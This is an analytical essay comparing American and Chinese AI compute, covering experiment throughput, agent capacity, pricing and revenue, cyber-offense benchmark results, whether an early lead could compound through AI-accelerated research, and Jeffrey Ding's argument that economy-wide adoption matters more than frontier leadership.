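More computing power brings diminishing returns in the quality of a single model, but these matter much less for how many experiments a developer can run or how many customers it can serve.

OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. At 40 per cent of rated speed, a million H100e could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about 15 hours. A developer with a seventh as many would need more than four days. The delay would hardly matter for one run, but researchers find better methods by running many experiments. Over a year, the larger developer could make nearly 600 such runs and the smaller one about 80. The extra runs are worth less on average, because researchers test their best ideas first.

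Inference capacity grows almost in proportion to hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the best models. If national shares stay the same, that means 24 to 123 million in the United States and 3 to 17 million in China. With efficient open-weight models, the worldwide total runs into the billions, so China could close the gap in numbers by using weaker agents. Whether weaker agents are good enough depends on the work. Ten mediocre agents can answer ten times as many customer emails as one, but they may all fail at a programming task that a single better agent can finish.

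Developers on both sides have to raise their prices, ration each customer's use or offer a smaller model when demand exceeds capacity. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent by May 2026, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceXAI's first Colossus site and part of the second. The first site has about 300,000 H100e, roughly a tenth of what all Chinese developers can use.

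Chinese developers have been raising prices too, Z.ai most openly. In AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, one insider says the companies are moving from low-end to premium products, even if they lose some customers.

Chinese models remain cheap by American standards. Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less to use than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and, according to Axios, outranked it. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July Chinese companies supplied the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. They can succeed in this way without many chips in China, because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 on Nvidia H200s, B200s and B300s. American compute can therefore serve the users of Chinese models, although the company that owns the chips then collects much of the money.

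The gap is largest in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Compute cannot be the only reason, because OpenAI and Anthropic together used the equivalent of about 2.9 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, almost the same as ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese developers. The difference must come largely from higher prices, better models and customers who are more willing to pay. An analysis in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes a general belief among Chinese start-ups that neither consumers nor businesses in China will pay for AI software, so developers try to sell abroad.

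The comparison is rough in other ways. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The American companies' compute has also grown since the end of 2025.

Revenue matters for the future because it pays for more chips. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that compute accounts for more than half the costs of Anthropic and of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Z.ai had revenue of about $105 million in 2025 and lost about $680 million, according to an April 2026 article in Fortune. Income limits what a company can spend on compute, as it limited what countries could spend on war, unless somebody else is willing to pay. Investors have been willing so far. Z.ai was worth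 $7 billion when it went public in January and $65 billion by July.

There is much less evidence on the link to military power. Cyber operations are the best-documented case because CAISI measures them directly. In one of its tests, a model receives a version of Chrome's software with a known flaw and has to build an attack that uses the flaw. GLM-5.2 reached 21 per cent of the possible stages and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57 per cent. Running more agents also helps here, since each can search a different program for flaws. A defender with a better model and more agents could find and fix many flaws in its own software before a rival had a model able to find them. Six months may be enough for well-run organisations, but many others take longer to install fixes.

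### A rivalry without attrition

Numbers were so powerful in the Second World War partly because each side used them to destroy the other's. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple rule for battles in which every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon. If the weapons are equally good, then:

survivors² = larger force² − smaller force²

By this rule, 720 tanks fighting 100 identical ones would destroy them all and lose only 7. Real battles rarely follow the rule closely, but it shows why an advantage in numbers could grow during the fighting, since the smaller side faced even worse odds as it lost tanks.

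In peacetime, a larger American stock of compute does not stop a Chinese data centre from working or make a Chinese model less capable. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can destroy them. The United States therefore has to gain its advantage by doing more with its chips.

Commercial competition wears companies down, because a company that loses customers may be unable to pay for its next model. But a losing company can survive as long as investors or a government support it, and its engineers and chips can pass to a rival in the same country. An American victory in the market could therefore bankrupt several Chinese developers without reducing China's total compute.

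A country that stops adding chips soon has a negligible share of the world's compute, but the amount it has may still be enough. A model that can translate a contract today will translate it just as well in 2030, unlike a bomber that could survive in 1940 but was easy to shoot down in 1944. But where models compete directly, as in attacking and defending computer networks, the weaker one remains at a disadvantage however good it is.

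A short contest favours whichever country is ahead when it begins. In a six-month crisis, a country six months behind would reach its rival's starting point only as the crisis ended, and neither side could build many new fabs or power stations in that time. The United States would have the better models and about seven times as much compute on its own soil. In a contest of ten or fifteen years, the ability to make chips and power them would matter far more than today's stock of compute.

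### Whether an early lead could grow

Some researchers expect the contest to be short because AI will soon do much of the work of improving AI. A developer with better models would then improve them faster, and its lead would grow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says compute is arguably the biggest driver of AI progress currently. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario his group published, projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Each would think 50 times as fast as a human, and together they would use only 6 per cent of the company's compute.

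A developer's lead could grow once its models speed up its research. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead when its models become good enough to triple the pace of its research. By the time a Chinese developer reaches the same point, six months later, the American one has made 18 months of progress at the old pace. If the Chinese developer's research then triples in speed too, the developer is still six months behind, but the gap in ability is three times as large as before. If it has too few chips to run as many AI researchers as the American developer, or to test their ideas, it falls further behind every month.

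Developers are using AI more in research. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. But this measures spending, and is weak evidence of how much faster the research goes.

The argument depends on what limits AI research. If researchers mainly lack time to think and write code, a million AI assistants working around the clock would speed it up enormously. If they mainly lack compute for experiments, the assistants would have to share the same chips, and research might accelerate only a little. In that case, the country with the most chips would still move fastest. Ideas may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which would slow the leader before the follower. And a follower could keep copying published methods and distilling the leader's models, unless the leader kept its best models to itself.

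Compute could also build an advantage more slowly, through the economy. Hanso (2025) quotes Heim's argument that an advantage in compute grows over time into a broader economic one. A country running more AI agents could get more work done, earn more from it and buy more chips. This argument depends on businesses putting the agents to good use, but not on AI being able to do research.

### Whether adoption matters more

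Jeffrey Ding doubts that having the most advanced AI model matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a technology with many uses, such as electricity, strengthens the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, which is often not the country that leads in inventing it. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest industrial power. Ding attributes this to American factories, which adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and to American colleges, which trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. The same methods later let American plants produce weapons in large quantities.

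Firms took decades to adopt electricity widely. If AI spreads at a similar pace, a six-month lead in the best model will matter little compared with the years firms spend reorganising their work. Even if AI spreads several times faster, a country with better training, management and data could gain more from a slightly older model than a rival gains from the best one.

It is less clear whether this favours China. Cheap open-weight models suit a strategy of wide adoption, and Chinese factories already install more than half of the world's new industrial robots. The June Fortune article argues that such models are spreading among start-ups, universities and medium-sized firms around the world. But Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, considers revenue the best measure of how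 far companies have deployed AI, and by that measure China is far behind. Revenue undercounts Chinese deployment, though, because a factory that downloads a free model pays its developer nothing.

A country that adopted AI widely would still need chips, because every agent needs them to run. China has more than 700 million workers. At the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate, and with a tenth of the world's computing capacity, it could run one agent based on the best models for about every 40 workers. The United States, with around 160 million workers, could run one for roughly every 1.3 workers. China would have to equip most of its workforce with smaller, cheaper models, or wait until its factories could supply many more chips.
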